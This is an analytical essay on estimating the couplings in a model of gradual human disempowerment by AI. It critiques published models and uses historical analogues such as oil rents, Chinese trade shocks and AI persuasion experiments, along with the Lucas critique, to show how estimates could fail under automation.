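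Calibrating the couplings one at a time, with one study of lobbying, another of the media and so on, can leave L uncertain. Suppose five of the six links in the running model are known to be exactly 0.4 and the sixth lies somewhere between 0.1 and 1.5. L could then be anything from 0.44 to 1.22, so five perfect studies would not show which side of the threshold society is on. Data on how all three domains move together might constrain L better, even if they left every link uncertain.

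Some evidence suggests that the stiff parameter combinations in economic models are the ones that matter for thresholds. *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Agent-Based Models* (2021) studies a simulated economy of many interacting agents and finds that parameters tied to phase transitions dominate the stiffest combinations. Phase transitions are abrupt switches between kinds of behaviour, such as high and low unemployment. In *Navigating through Economic Complexity* (2024), Bouchaud argues that modellers should map these transitions before calibrating their models. Bouchaud's example, a simple simulated economy called Mark-0, has about ten parameters, but its outcome depends largely on two: how fast firms hire relative to how fast they fire, and how much debt they can take on.

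But whether a combination is stiff depends on the output. In the running model, g is stiff for the final loss, the outcome people care about, because it largely determines that loss. It hardly affects the early years, so it is sloppy for the data people will have in time to act on.

### When the prediction needs what the data left loose

Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) state in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* that a sloppy model's predictions are reliable as long as they depend on the same stiff parameter combinations as the data. In effect, the model then interpolates between existing observations.

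In the symmetric example above, a recovery rate of 0.2 with links of 0.08 and a recovery rate of 0.1 with links of 0.03 both lead to a final loss of 50 percent, so an analyst can forecast that loss without knowing which pair is right. But if a government removes all six links, the loss falls to 10 percent with the first pair and only to 20 percent with the second. The original forecast depended only on r − 2k, while the loss without links depends on r alone, which the data don't determine. The same problem can arise without any policy if a new regime begins in which AI strengthens the links but leaves recovery unchanged, because the old data are then no longer enough to predict the final loss.

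Better parameter estimates don't necessarily solve this. Other researchers had picked five experiments, out of more than 160,000 candidates, that should have determined every parameter of the 48-parameter growth-factor model to within 10 percent. *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) simulated these experiments with a more detailed 70-parameter model, which stood in for reality, and then fitted the 48-parameter model to the results. The misfit would have been around 7,000 if the simpler model had been adequate, but it was never below 96,000. The parameters were still fairly well constrained, to within about 40 percent, but the model had lost its predictive power. Details missing from the simpler model had made no difference in the original experiments but affected the results of the new ones.

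The growth-factor data were simulated, but White and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in real data on small-intestine cells after radiation. When they added experiments chosen to estimate the parameters more precisely, the model's own error rose from 0.76 to 2.0 times the measurement noise. For societies, full automation would be an experiment under new conditions, and a model that fits today's economy may omit the details that become important under those conditions.

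### A fitted model of human skills

*The enrichment paradox* takes a parameter that one dataset couldn't identify, finds data that can, and then claims a threshold that depends on parameters the fit never touched. Its model has two equations:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

H is human capability and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, both between 0 and 1. Capability grows with practice at a learning rate α and fades with disuse at a forgetting rate β. The constant ε, set at 0.01, allows people to relearn from almost nothing. Delegation grows when the AI's capability K exceeds H, with a sensitivity γ. Social pressure δ, which depends on average delegation D̄, also increases delegation. The equations form a loop in which less capable people delegate more, practise less and become even less capable.

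The data are mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international school tests. The OECD average fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. With smartphone and mobile internet use as a proxy for D, the capability equation fits the seven averages from those years well. But the profile likelihood for the learning rate α is flat from 0.0001 to 0.1, so all values in that range fit equally well.

The paper then fits 102 scores from 15 countries, using each country's internet adoption, which ranges from 2 percent in Indonesia in 2003 to 97 percent in Sweden in 2022. All countries share the same α and β. The profile now has a clear minimum at α = 0.013, with a 95 percent interval of 0.008 to 0.038, and the estimate of β is 0.004. The different adoption curves serve the same purpose as extra inputs in a compartment model, and the fit is a good demonstration of how variation between countries can help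 estimate α.

The estimate is precise only compared with the flat profile. Suppose delegation stays at 80 percent forever and β is 0.004. In the capability equation, H eventually falls to about 0.04 if α is 0.013, but settles near 0.59 if α is 0.038, which is still inside the interval. A full calculation would refit β for each α, which could narrow the gap. Twenty years of scores can't show which value of H is right because the equation takes centuries to reach either one.

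The paper also reports that its capability equation beats the alternatives on BIC, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The equation scores 521 with 3 parameters, while exponential decay scores 547 with 16. But 15 of those 16 are starting levels, one for each country. The capability equation also needs a starting level for each country, and the count of 3 leaves these out. Including them would add about 69 to its score, making it worse than exponential decay's, unless refitting the starting levels improved the fit considerably.

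A bigger problem for the threshold is that the fit takes adoption as given. It uses only the capability equation, which doesn't contain γ, δ or K, so the scores would fit equally well if falling capability had no effect on delegation. In the running model's terms, the fit estimates only one of the loop's two links. The paper cites evidence for the other link, for instance that less experienced programmers accept more of an AI assistant's suggestions. This evidence supports the direction of the effect but doesn't give its strength.

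It is also unclear whether internet adoption lowered the scores. In support, the paper says that the decline began before COVID-19, that it was steeper where adoption was higher, and that any other cause would have to track adoption across 15 countries. The first point is true but weak, because 17 of the 28 points were lost between 2018 and 2022. Other causes could plausibly meet the last condition, because many things about schools and families changed over the same two decades, often earlier in richer countries. The paper says it can't establish causation. Students with internet access also don't necessarily delegate mathematics to a machine. If they delegated a tenth as much as the adoption figures suggest, β would have to be ten times as high to produce the same amount of forgetting.

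The main result, that human capability collapses once AI capability passes about 0.85, comes from simulations of 100 individuals over 200 steps. The paper reports that this threshold stays between 0.82 and 0.92 when the parameters vary. But those runs used learning rates of 0.02 to 0.10 and forgetting rates of 0.01 to 0.10, so both PISA estimates lie outside the tested ranges. The paper says that slower forgetting raises the threshold, which is plausible, but gives no threshold for the PISA values. The runs also changed only one parameter at a time, started from older baseline values, and in one case produced a threshold of 0.925, above the reported range.

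The sensitivity table doesn't vary the starting point, which may matter most. The simulated people begin with a capability of 0.8 and delegate 10 percent of their tasks. In the equations, the state in which people keep their skills is stable until K reaches 1. The paper's calculations show that a population starting at 0.95 and delegating 2 percent keeps nearly all its capability for every K below 1. So the 0.85 threshold is partly a result of where the simulation begins, and the PISA fit implies another starting point, about 0.64 for the OECD average in 2003. The paper calls the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model, though the abstract presents it less cautiously.

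It proposes randomised trials that vary people's access to AI and then measure their skills, which would improve the estimates of α and β. Estimating the return link would take a different trial, in which researchers train some people and not others, give everyone the same AI, and record how much each group delegates.

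## Taking estimates from historical analogues

When no dataset covers a link, an analyst can take a value from an **analogue**, a past case that resembles the future one in some stated respect. The two cases should share the mechanism that produces the link. For example, a government funded by oil revenue can do without its citizens' taxes, and so could a government funded by AI revenue, even though oil and AI have little else in common.

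The analyst starts by naming which of the six couplings to estimate, because a finding that "the economy affects society" doesn't belong to any one of them. The analyst then looks for cases with the same mechanism, including cases where little happened, since a collection of disasters makes any link look strong. The next step is converting each effect into the units of g, the points of human influence that one domain eventually loses for each point lost in another. This is usually the hardest step, because researchers measure votes and attitudes, neither of which is the same as influence. The analyst also has to judge whether each study's comparison rules out other causes. Finally, the analyst has to widen the uncertainty, because a society transformed by AI might differ from all the past cases.

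### Oil and governments that don't need taxpayers

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, helped to establish the best-known analogue for how the economy affects politics. He argues that rulers can use a large oil income to cut taxes and buy support, which prolongs authoritarian rule. Political scientists call a country that lives on such income a rentier state.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways. They collected data going back to 1800, controlled for each country's permanent characteristics, and found no sign that oil hinders democracy.

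Andersen and Ross (2014) returned to the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and point out that countries produced almost no oil for most of those two centuries. Before 1918, no country produced $100 worth per person in a year, and as late as 1949 only four did. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, or five times the rate if only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers.

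Their explanation is that foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. If they are right, oil had almost no effect on democracy while companies collected the income, but a strong effect once governments did. An analyst who uses oil as an analogue for AI therefore has to judge who will collect the income from AI. If it goes mainly to private firms, the period before 1980 may be the better match, and it suggests that this mechanism links economic and political influence only weakly.

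Andersen and Ross also show why an analogue needs a comparison group. Haber and Menaldo studied 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that 45 were unharmed or even helped, largely because most had become more democratic. But countries without oil had become democratic faster.

Researchers still disagree about whether oil income hinders democracy, so a range estimated from oil would have to include zero. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) finds no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and civil rights. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner) suggests the effect may exist only in certain periods or places, and notes that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource income helped make them rich.

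An analyst also has to decide which parameter of the model the estimate should change. When a country becomes democratic, its people regain political influence, so slower transitions suggest a lower recovery rate in politics rather than a stronger spillover from the economy. Suppose that all six links are 0.3 and direct pressure is 8 percent in every domain, so that each domain loses 20 percent. Halving the recovery rate in politics alone doubles the direct pressure on politics and both of the links into it. The loop gain L rises from 0.32 to 0.56, and the political loss rises to 61 percent. Using the oil evidence to double only the link from the economy to politics would give a much smaller loss.

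### Trade shocks and the direction of the effect

The causal design is stronger for the surge in Chinese exports after 2000, which destroyed many factory jobs in some parts of the United States and few in others. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues measured each area's exposure by the growth of Chinese imports in each industry, weighted by the industry's initial share of local jobs. They used only the growth that came from China's rising ability to export, so that changes in American demand would not distort the result.

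Between the presidential elections of 2000 and 2008, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.91 percentage points more in a county heavily exposed to Chinese trade (at the 75th percentile) than in a lightly exposed one (at the 25th). The standard error implies a 95 percent interval from roughly zero to 1.9 points. For Congress, the same difference in exposure raised the chance of electing a conservative Republican by 14.6 percentage points between 2002 and 2010, mostly by lowering the chance of electing a moderate Democrat. In places where white voters were a minority, exposure helped liberal Democrats instead. Che and co-authors found that exposure hurt Republican presidential candidates between 1992 and 2008. Autor and colleagues reply that this estimate covers an earlier period and comes from a single regression that is hard to interpret.

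If the heavily exposed areas lost two more points of economic influence than the lightly exposed ones (an illustrative number), and each point of vote swing counts as a point of lost political influence, these results give a g_PE of about 0.46. Using the congressional result instead gives 7.3. The first value is below the critical value of 0.5 and the second is far above it, even though both come from the same shock, country and research team.

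Neither conversion is convincing, because people who change their vote after losing their jobs are using their political influence. Autor and colleagues cite work by Feigenbaum and Hall, who found that members of Congress from exposed districts gave more support to protectionist trade bills, and that the increase was about twice as large in competitive districts as in safe ones. That looks like balancing feedback, which would belong in the recovery rate r. Entering it as a coupling would make the forecast more pessimistic when the evidence should make it more optimistic. Polarisation could still weaken voters' influence in the long run, for instance by making Congress less able to act, but vote shares don't measure this.

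The design also leaves out anything that affects all counties equally. If every district had responded to Chinese imports by demanding the same tariff, a comparison between districts would show no response.

Industrial robots are a closer analogue to AI than imports are, because in both cases a machine replaces the worker. Economists have studied the effect of robots on voting with similar comparisons between areas. The political reaction to AI may still be weaker than the reaction to trade. Autor and colleagues suggest that trade had such a strong political effect because it hurt an identifiable group of factory towns, whereas technological change has also affected wealthy cities full of office workers.

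The usual reference for the influence of wealth on policy is Gilens and Page's 2014 study of 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002. They concluded that when most citizens disagree with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lose. Critics reply that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most questions, which leaves few cases for testing whose views prevail. Even if the conclusion is right, it describes how much influence wealth had over two decades, whereas the coupling is how much more influence wealth would gain if wages became a smaller share of income. To estimate that, a study would need to follow policy as the distribution of income changed.

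### Media and persuasion

Two studies of the Fox News Channel have good designs for estimating how culture affects politics. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared towns whose cable companies carried the channel by 2000 with towns whose companies didn't. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used the channel's position in the cable line-up, which affects how many people watch it. Autor and colleagues cite both among the evidence that the media amplify polarisation. But a channel that moves votes from one party to another doesn't necessarily reduce the influence of voters as a group, so the conversion problem is the same as for trade.

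Experiments with AI have the advantage of testing the technology itself. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human persuader. A control group chatted about something non-political. Relative to that group, ordinary people recruited online as persuaders shifted opinion by 4.7 points, and elite competitive debaters shifted it by 8.3. The AI shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

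The advantage seems to come from the volume of information. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than coached debaters. People in an experiment may read long replies more patiently than voters do on their phones, so the advantage could shrink outside the laboratory.

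Most of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI also did better than professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, but the researchers couldn't detect an effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

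To estimate a long-run g, a modeller needs both the initial effect and the rate at which it fades. If the decay is steady, a fall from 12.9 to 1.9 points in ten months means a rate of about 2.3 a year, and one such conversation every year would hold opinion about 5.6 points from where it would otherwise be. One conversation a month would give 67 points, which is not credible because it assumes that the twelfth conversation moves a person as much as the first. Experiments would have to repeat the conversations to show how the effects add up. The decay may not be steady either. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that only 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. At that rate, almost nothing would remain after ten months, so some of the change may fade quickly while a small part lasts.

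These shifts are also only the first half of the link, since opinions still have to change votes or policy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that Lin and colleagues persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland with AI, mainly by presenting facts and evidence. But rival campaigns could use the same tools and cancel each other out. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that persuasive AI could strengthen those who are already powerful, but also that it could help small charities and activists compete with them, so it is uncertain whether the coupling is positive or negative.

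### The links that would close the loop

The studies above bear on three of the six links: from the economy to politics, from culture to politics, and from the economy to culture. The evidence on the last is thin. Autor and colleagues found that areas more exposed to Chinese imports shifted their television viewing towards Fox News.

These cases include no comparable analogue for the other three links, which run from politics to the economy, from politics to culture and from culture to the economy. Kulveit and colleagues give historical examples of all three, but no effect sizes. *Memetic Capture* doesn't estimate the links in its loop either, but it proposes an index of human influence on culture, which would combine measures such as the share of widely consumed works created mainly by people. The index would help to measure y_C, but not the links into or out of it.

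Only three of the six links have evidence. They lead from the economy to culture and from both of them to politics, and none leads back. Every term in the formula for L contains at least one of the missing links, so even perfect estimates of the other three couldn't show whether there is any feedback, let alone whether it sustains itself.

Cases where people lost influence in one domain first would be good candidates for estimating the missing links. For the link from politics to the economy, an economic historian could study groups that lost the right to vote while they still had their jobs and property, and compare their later wages with those of similar groups that kept the vote.

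### Pooling three estimates

Suppose an analyst finds three usable analogues, which give couplings of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.55. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the studies above. Suppose also that all six links have the same strength g, so the critical value is 0.5. The mean of the three estimates is 0.33, well below the critical value.

But the analyst wants to know about a fourth case, and the first three differ a lot. Their standard deviation is 0.20. To find the chance that the fourth is above 0.5, the analyst divides the distance from the mean by the uncertainty about a new case:

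t = (0.5 − 0.333)/(0.202·√(1 + 1/3)) = 0.71

Under the square root, the 1 represents the variation between cases and the 1/3 represents the uncertainty in a mean of three cases. The result follows a t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of cases. This distribution has much fatter tails than the normal distribution because three cases give only a rough estimate of how much such cases vary. The chance of exceeding 0.71 is about 27 percent.

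A society transformed by AI would be one case and could be well above the average of all such cases, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to use the uncertainty in the mean alone. That gives 14 percent, which is the chance that the average is above 0.5.

The 27 percent depends on giving the three estimates equal weight and on treating them, and the future case, as independent draws from the same bell curve. The shape of the curve doesn't matter much here. Repeating the calculation with logarithms rules out the negative couplings that a bell curve allows, and still gives 27 percent. The choice of cases matters more. If the analyst drops the case with 0.55 as not a proper analogue, the chance falls to 14 percent, even though two cases provide less information about the variation than three. The analyst should therefore settle the criteria for choosing cases before seeing the estimates.

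So far the calculation treats AI as another case from the same population as the analogues. To allow for the difference, the analyst can add a transfer error. An error with a standard deviation of 0.2 raises the chance of exceeding the critical value to about 32 percent if the t distribution keeps its shape. Wider errors can bring the chance closer to 50 percent but not above it, because the mean stays below the critical value. A higher mean can raise it above 50 percent. If AI makes the couplings one and a half times as strong as in the analogues, the mean moves to 0.5 and the chance is 50 percent. Pooling more analogues cannot show whether relationships measured before AI will still hold at all.

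If the pooled mean of 0.33 applies only to the three links with evidence, the other three would each need a strength of about 0.74 for the feedback to sustain itself. The analogues can't show whether that is likely.

### Auditing a calibration from the literature

Sahoo's model of human decision-making capacity is a published example of calibration by analogue. The rates come from earlier studies of outsourcing, privatisation and skill loss, and the equation is

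C_{t+1} = C_t·(1 − δ·D_t − α)

where C is the capacity left in year t, D is the share of decisions that institutions delegate to AI, and δ and α are the yearly erosion from delegation (8 percent in the baseline) and from disuse (9 percent). α applies only in years when the capacity goes unused. With the baseline values, Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years.

Sahoo cites monthly losses of 5 to 20 percent for individual skills and incorrectly converts them to about 8 to 12 percent a year. A skill that loses 5 percent a month keeps 0.95¹², or 54 percent, of its level after a year, so the yearly loss is 46 percent. At 20 percent a month, the yearly loss is 93 percent. A yearly loss of 9 percent would be only 0.8 percent a month. Later in the same appendix, Sahoo equates 10 to 20 percent a month with 60 to 95 percent a year, which is roughly right and contradicts the earlier figure.

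Some of the evidence for δ has the same problem. Sahoo cites a drop of 10 to 15 percent a month in people's ability to correct an AI's decisions, then treats it as 10 to 15 percent a year. Other sources give losses per task cycle or per change of staff, which can't be converted to yearly rates without knowing how often those events happen.

Correcting the conversion would greatly change the forecast. If institutions delegate everything and capacity goes unused from the start, the baseline rates leave 2 to 6 percent of capacity after 15 to 20 years. With α at 46 percent, capacity would reach that level in four or five years. This result shows that monthly skill loss in individuals is a poor analogue for the decline of an institution, which can hire and train new people. It isn't a reason to believe in a collapse within five years.

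Sahoo's sources look doubtful. *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, cited for the monthly loss of skills, concerns memory that lasts for seconds. Sahoo cites a paper on a serial reaction time task, a laboratory exercise, as evidence on professional expertise. The source for the loss of capability when organisations replace their leaders is called *Feeding the beast: Superintelligence, corporate capitalism and the end of humanity*. A title alone doesn't prove that a paper lacks the figure. The figure for the yearly loss of capability after British prisons were privatised is more clearly doubtful, because Sahoo cites a 1989 book for it and Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992.

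The results don't fit the equation well either. Under the same assumption of full delegation, the slowest rates leave 8 to 13 percent of capacity after the 40 to 50 years Sahoo reports, more than the baseline leaves at its own point of no return. If the point of no return is a fixed level of capacity, the scenarios must differ in more than the two rates. They may also differ in how fast delegation grows, for which the paper gives no specific formula. Sahoo also reports that a full package of reforms puts capacity on a path to recovery, but the equation can't produce a recovery.

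The paper includes one dataset of its own, which shows US federal spending on prevention and long-term planning falling from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. Sahoo describes this as a fall from 86 to 52 percent of total federal spending, which can't be right, since the federal government spent well over $2 trillion in 2007. The dollar figures, if correct, amount to a decline of 2.8 percent a year, while even the slowest scenario has capacity falling by up to 5 percent a year, and the baseline by up to 17 percent. Spending is only a rough stand-in for capacity, though, and AI wasn't running the budget in those years.

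## Checking whether relationships measured before AI will still hold

An estimate of how strongly two kinds of influence are linked can be accurate for the society that produced the data but wrong for an automated one, because the link may change. Economists met this problem with the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many of them thought a government could use the curve to choose less unemployment by accepting more inflation. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas explained in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* why the relationship would break down once a government tried to use it.

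The suppliers in Lucas's example see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price rises, they can't tell whether customers want more of the product, which would make extra production worthwhile, or whether all prices are rising, which wouldn't. They assume a bit of both and produce somewhat more. For the whole economy, this gives

output above normal = θ·β·(actual inflation − expected inflation)

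where β is how strongly suppliers respond to a rise in their relative price, and θ is the share of an unexpected price rise that they attribute to their own market.

Suppose that θ·β is 0.5 and that inflation has averaged 2 percent for years. Whenever it reaches 4 percent, output is 1 percent above normal, and a statistician finds a stable relationship between inflation and output. But if the government holds inflation at 4 percent permanently, people come to expect it, and output returns to normal.

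The slope can change as well. In Lucas's model, it depends on θ = τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level around its expected value. If the two variances are equal, θ is 0.5. If erratic policy doubles the standard deviation of the general price level, θ falls to 0.2, because suppliers learn that a higher price usually reflects inflation. A coupling is also a slope that summarises how people and institutions respond, so it could change for similar reasons.

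Assuming that a past relationship still holds can cause large errors. Lucas considered an investment tax credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one. Firms rush to invest while the credit lasts, so switching it on raises the capital they want about 4.5 times as much as a forecast that treats it as permanent would predict. Lucas expected the ratio to be smaller if investment delays were more realistic.

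Lucas proposed estimating how behaviour depends on policy, so that a forecaster can work out how people would behave under a new policy. Later economists tried to do this using "deep" parameters, which describe people's preferences and the available technology and should therefore stay the same when policy changes. This approach is weak for AI because AI changes the technology itself. Lucas also thought that people's responses would be predictable only if they understood the new policy, and no one will announce a rule for how AI will spread.

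### How often the warning matters

Sims (1982), in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, called the critique a "cautionary footnote" to ordinary policy analysis. He argued that permanent changes of regime are rare by definition, and that most apparent ones are political swings back and forth. If the data cover several of these swings, a statistical model can capture how the economy responds without a theory of expectations.

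This is a good defence of everyday forecasting, but it offers little help with full automation. Sims accepts that statistical models become unreliable far outside the conditions that produced their data, and adds that a series of ordinary changes can also take them that far. If the money supply usually moves randomly up or down by 3 percent a quarter, twelve rises of 3 percent in a row are as unfamiliar as one huge jump. Likewise, each year's automation might look normal even if the whole sequence has no precedent.

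Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, tested Lucas's recommendation to derive behaviour from forward-looking decisions. They fitted small models of the US economy to data from 1966 to 1997 and checked whether the equations for inflation and demand had changed after 1979, when the Federal Reserve changed how it controlled interest rates. Some models followed Lucas's recommendation, while another extrapolated from the past and so should have been more vulnerable to the change. They found no significant change in the backward-looking model (p = 0.35) but clear signs of change in the forward-looking ones.

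The comparison favors the backward-looking model less clearly than it first appears to. In the simplest forward-looking model, only the average levels of inflation and output had shifted, and the slopes passed the stability test. In the version with more realistic shocks, a correction for the small sample raised the p-value from 0.0015 to 0.11. When Estrella and Fuhrer tested for a break at an unknown date, the backward-looking model also failed, though by a smaller margin. The safest conclusion is that a parameter described as "deep" can still be unstable.

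In *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, Hurtado found that most parameters drifted in a model built on foundations that policy changes were not supposed to affect. Dean and Schuh found that many such parameters shifted around the 2007 financial crisis.

Long-run data give Lucas's warning some support. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith used British data from 1857 to 1987 and American data from 1892 to 1987, and found large shifts in how wages responded when the behaviour of inflation changed. The two main shifts came with the end of the classical gold standard in 1914 and the breakdown of the Bretton Woods currency system in the late 1960s. By contrast, Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found that the 1979 policy change had little direct effect on the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but substantially changed the relationship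 between short-term and long-term interest rates. One change can therefore alter some links and leave others alone, so the six couplings need separate checks.

### Why a coupling might change under AI

People may react to AI before it arrives, which is closest to the case Lucas had in mind. For example, Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to invest less in skills that machines might soon replace. A model of expectations could in principle capture these reactions.

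The link between two kinds of influence can also change because its mechanism depends on human participation, even if nobody's expectations change. Suppose a government taxes wages and profits at the same rate, so that the share of its revenue that comes from wages equals their share of national income. Suppose also that keeping citizens cooperative, with decent services and a real say in politics, costs a quarter of its revenue (an illustrative number). When the wage share falls from 60 to 50 percent, wages still bring in more revenue than cooperation costs, so politics changes little. When it falls from 30 to 20 percent, they bring in less, and the government no longer has a financial reason to keep citizens cooperative. The same ten-point economic loss then has a much larger political effect, and an economist who had measured only the first drop would have reported a weak link.

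The example assumes the government calculates like a business. The effect should be weaker where elections still work, because voters can remove a government that starts to neglect them. But the example shows how a state that comes to rely mainly on taxes from AI profits, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, could start to neglect its citizens without any warning in data from before AI.

Finally, governments may change the institutions. Human workers are covered by minimum wages, safety rules, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems have few equivalents. A law that taxed AI or changed who could own it might alter several couplings at once. Such changes are abrupt, so extending a trend can't predict them, and they may go in different directions in different countries. Jedlička gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, a single political decision that settled an industrial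 conflict over the width of railway tracks.

### A change too small to notice

Suppose all six links in the running model have the strength

g = 0.28 + 0.3a

where a is the share of work that machines do, counted from today's level. The numbers are illustrative. As a rises from 0 to 0.1, g rises only from 0.28 to 0.31. It passes the critical value of 0.5 near a = 0.73. If the direct pressure stays at 0.08, the loss becomes total even earlier, at a = 0.6.

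If an analyst estimates g before and after the first tenth of work is automated, with a standard error of 0.05 each time, the estimated change has a standard error of 0.07, more than twice the true change of 0.03. A standard test would find a significant change about 7 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if g had not changed at all. The analyst would need about 44 times as much data to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Extending a straight line through the two estimates to a = 0.73 gives a 95 percent interval for g from about −0.45 to 1.45, which is too wide to be useful.

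Even perfect estimates at those two points wouldn't settle the matter, because nothing guarantees a straight line. These three curves agree at both points:

| Automated share a | g = 0.28 + 0.3a | g = 0.28 + 3a² | g = 0.28 + 0.06a/(a + 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 1.03 | 0.33 |
| Passes 0.5 at | 0.73 | 0.27 | never |

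The second curve resembles the tax example, in which little happens at first and then a lot. The third would fit a society that adapts after an initial shock.

### Whether reactions would weaken or strengthen the links

The case for weaker links comes from Jedlička's critique of gradual scenarios, published in August 2026. If enough people mobilise in anticipation of powerful AI, they could redirect the technology before it arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". The workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation. Screenwriters, for example, have already gone on strike for rules on the use of AI.

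In the running example, a fairly small reaction could matter a great deal, because a higher recovery rate r lowers every coupling. If r were 16 percent higher at full automation than it is today, g would only just reach 0.5 instead of 0.58, and the loss would still be total. If r were 32 percent higher, the loss would stop at 50 percent.

Jedlička's historical cases are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s, but Jedlička concedes that the direct impact was often short-lived. The critique also says that people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" that defends the industry politically. Jedlička adds that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order, but does not predict the outcome.

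Kulveit and colleagues expect reactions to strengthen the links. Companies can use their gains from automation to lobby for more automation, and strikes lose their force when AI can do the strikers' work. If r fell steadily by a total of 20 percent as automation advanced, g in the example would pass 0.5 at a = 0.55 instead of 0.73.

Both cases could be right at different times. Skilled workers have the most leverage while firms still need them, so resistance may be strongest early on and fade as automation advances. In that case, links measured during the early backlash would look weaker than they later turn out to be.

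### Displacement and new tasks before and after 1987

This kind of drift has already happened in the American labour market. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) estimated the replacement of workers by machines (**displacement**) and the creation of new tasks for people (**reinstatement**). Both effects also appear in Chen's model of the labour share.

From 1947 to 1987, displacement and reinstatement were about equal, and total pay per head of population grew by 2.5 percent a year, according to *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary of the research by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that displacement was stronger and reinstatement considerably weaker from 1987 to 2017. Pay per head grew by only 1.33 percent a year, or about 50 percent over the thirty years, when at the earlier rate it would have doubled.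 Slower productivity growth explains part of the gap.

By 1987, forty years of data showed new tasks making up for lost ones, and an economist could easily have mistaken this balance for a law. In the running model, the loss of tasks (displacement) is part of the push u_E, and the creation of new ones (reinstatement) is part of the economy's recovery rate. The change in this balance after 1987 therefore increased the direct pressure on the economy, and a weaker recovery would also have strengthened the links from politics and culture to the economy.

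However, Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the two effects from changes in each industry's labour share that ordinary substitution between labour and capital couldn't explain, so an error in accounting for that substitution would carry over into the results. They did check their estimates against separate measures of automation and new tasks. The findings also cover only the economy, so they don't show that any link between economic, political and cultural influence has changed.

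### Checks an analyst can run

The simplest check is **subsample stability**, which is to estimate the coupling separately for two periods and test whether the values differ. The analyst should choose the dividing date from known events, such as a major change in the law, before looking at the estimates. It also helps to test all the equations together, as Estrella and Fuhrer did, because they found almost nothing when they tested single equations.

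A relationship may pass the test even though it has changed. Estrella and Fuhrer also fitted a rule for the Federal Reserve's interest rate to data up to 1979 and used it to predict later rates. The typical error rose from 0.77 to 1.85 percentage points, and historians of the Fed know that its methods changed that year. Yet one of their two formal tests found no significant break. An analyst should therefore report the smallest change that the test could reliably have detected. With standard errors of 0.05 in each period, that change is about 0.2, so the test could miss a rise in g from 0.28 to 0.48.

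Another option is to let the parameter g vary over time. In the usual version, g takes a small random step each year, so recent data count for more than old data. Such models can also help distinguish a change in the relationship itself from large departures from it. Ortmans (2020), in *Evolving Monetary Policy in the Aftermath of the Great Recession*, used one to study central banks after 2008 and found large departures from their usual rules, but no clear evidence that the rules themselves had changed.

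A model that assumes random steps forecasts a trend poorly, though. In the straight-line example, g passes 0.5 within 25 years if a rises by three percentage points a year. A model that starts from a known g of 0.28 and takes random steps with a standard deviation of 0.02 a year would give that outcome a probability of about 1.4 percent. Tracking the drift as new data arrive would correct the forecast, but only gradually.

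For long-range forecasts, it is better to model g as a function of automation, much as Lucas made behaviour a function of policy. The analyst fits g = g₀ + g₁·a to places or industries with different levels of automation. A wide range of levels makes extrapolation much more precise. Suppose the relationship is linear and the standard errors are the same as before. If one group of cases were at a = 0 and another at a = 0.5, the interval for g at a = 0.73 would shrink from [−0.45, 1.45] to [0.35, 0.65]. The analyst should also try curves like the other two in the table and report where each crosses the threshold.

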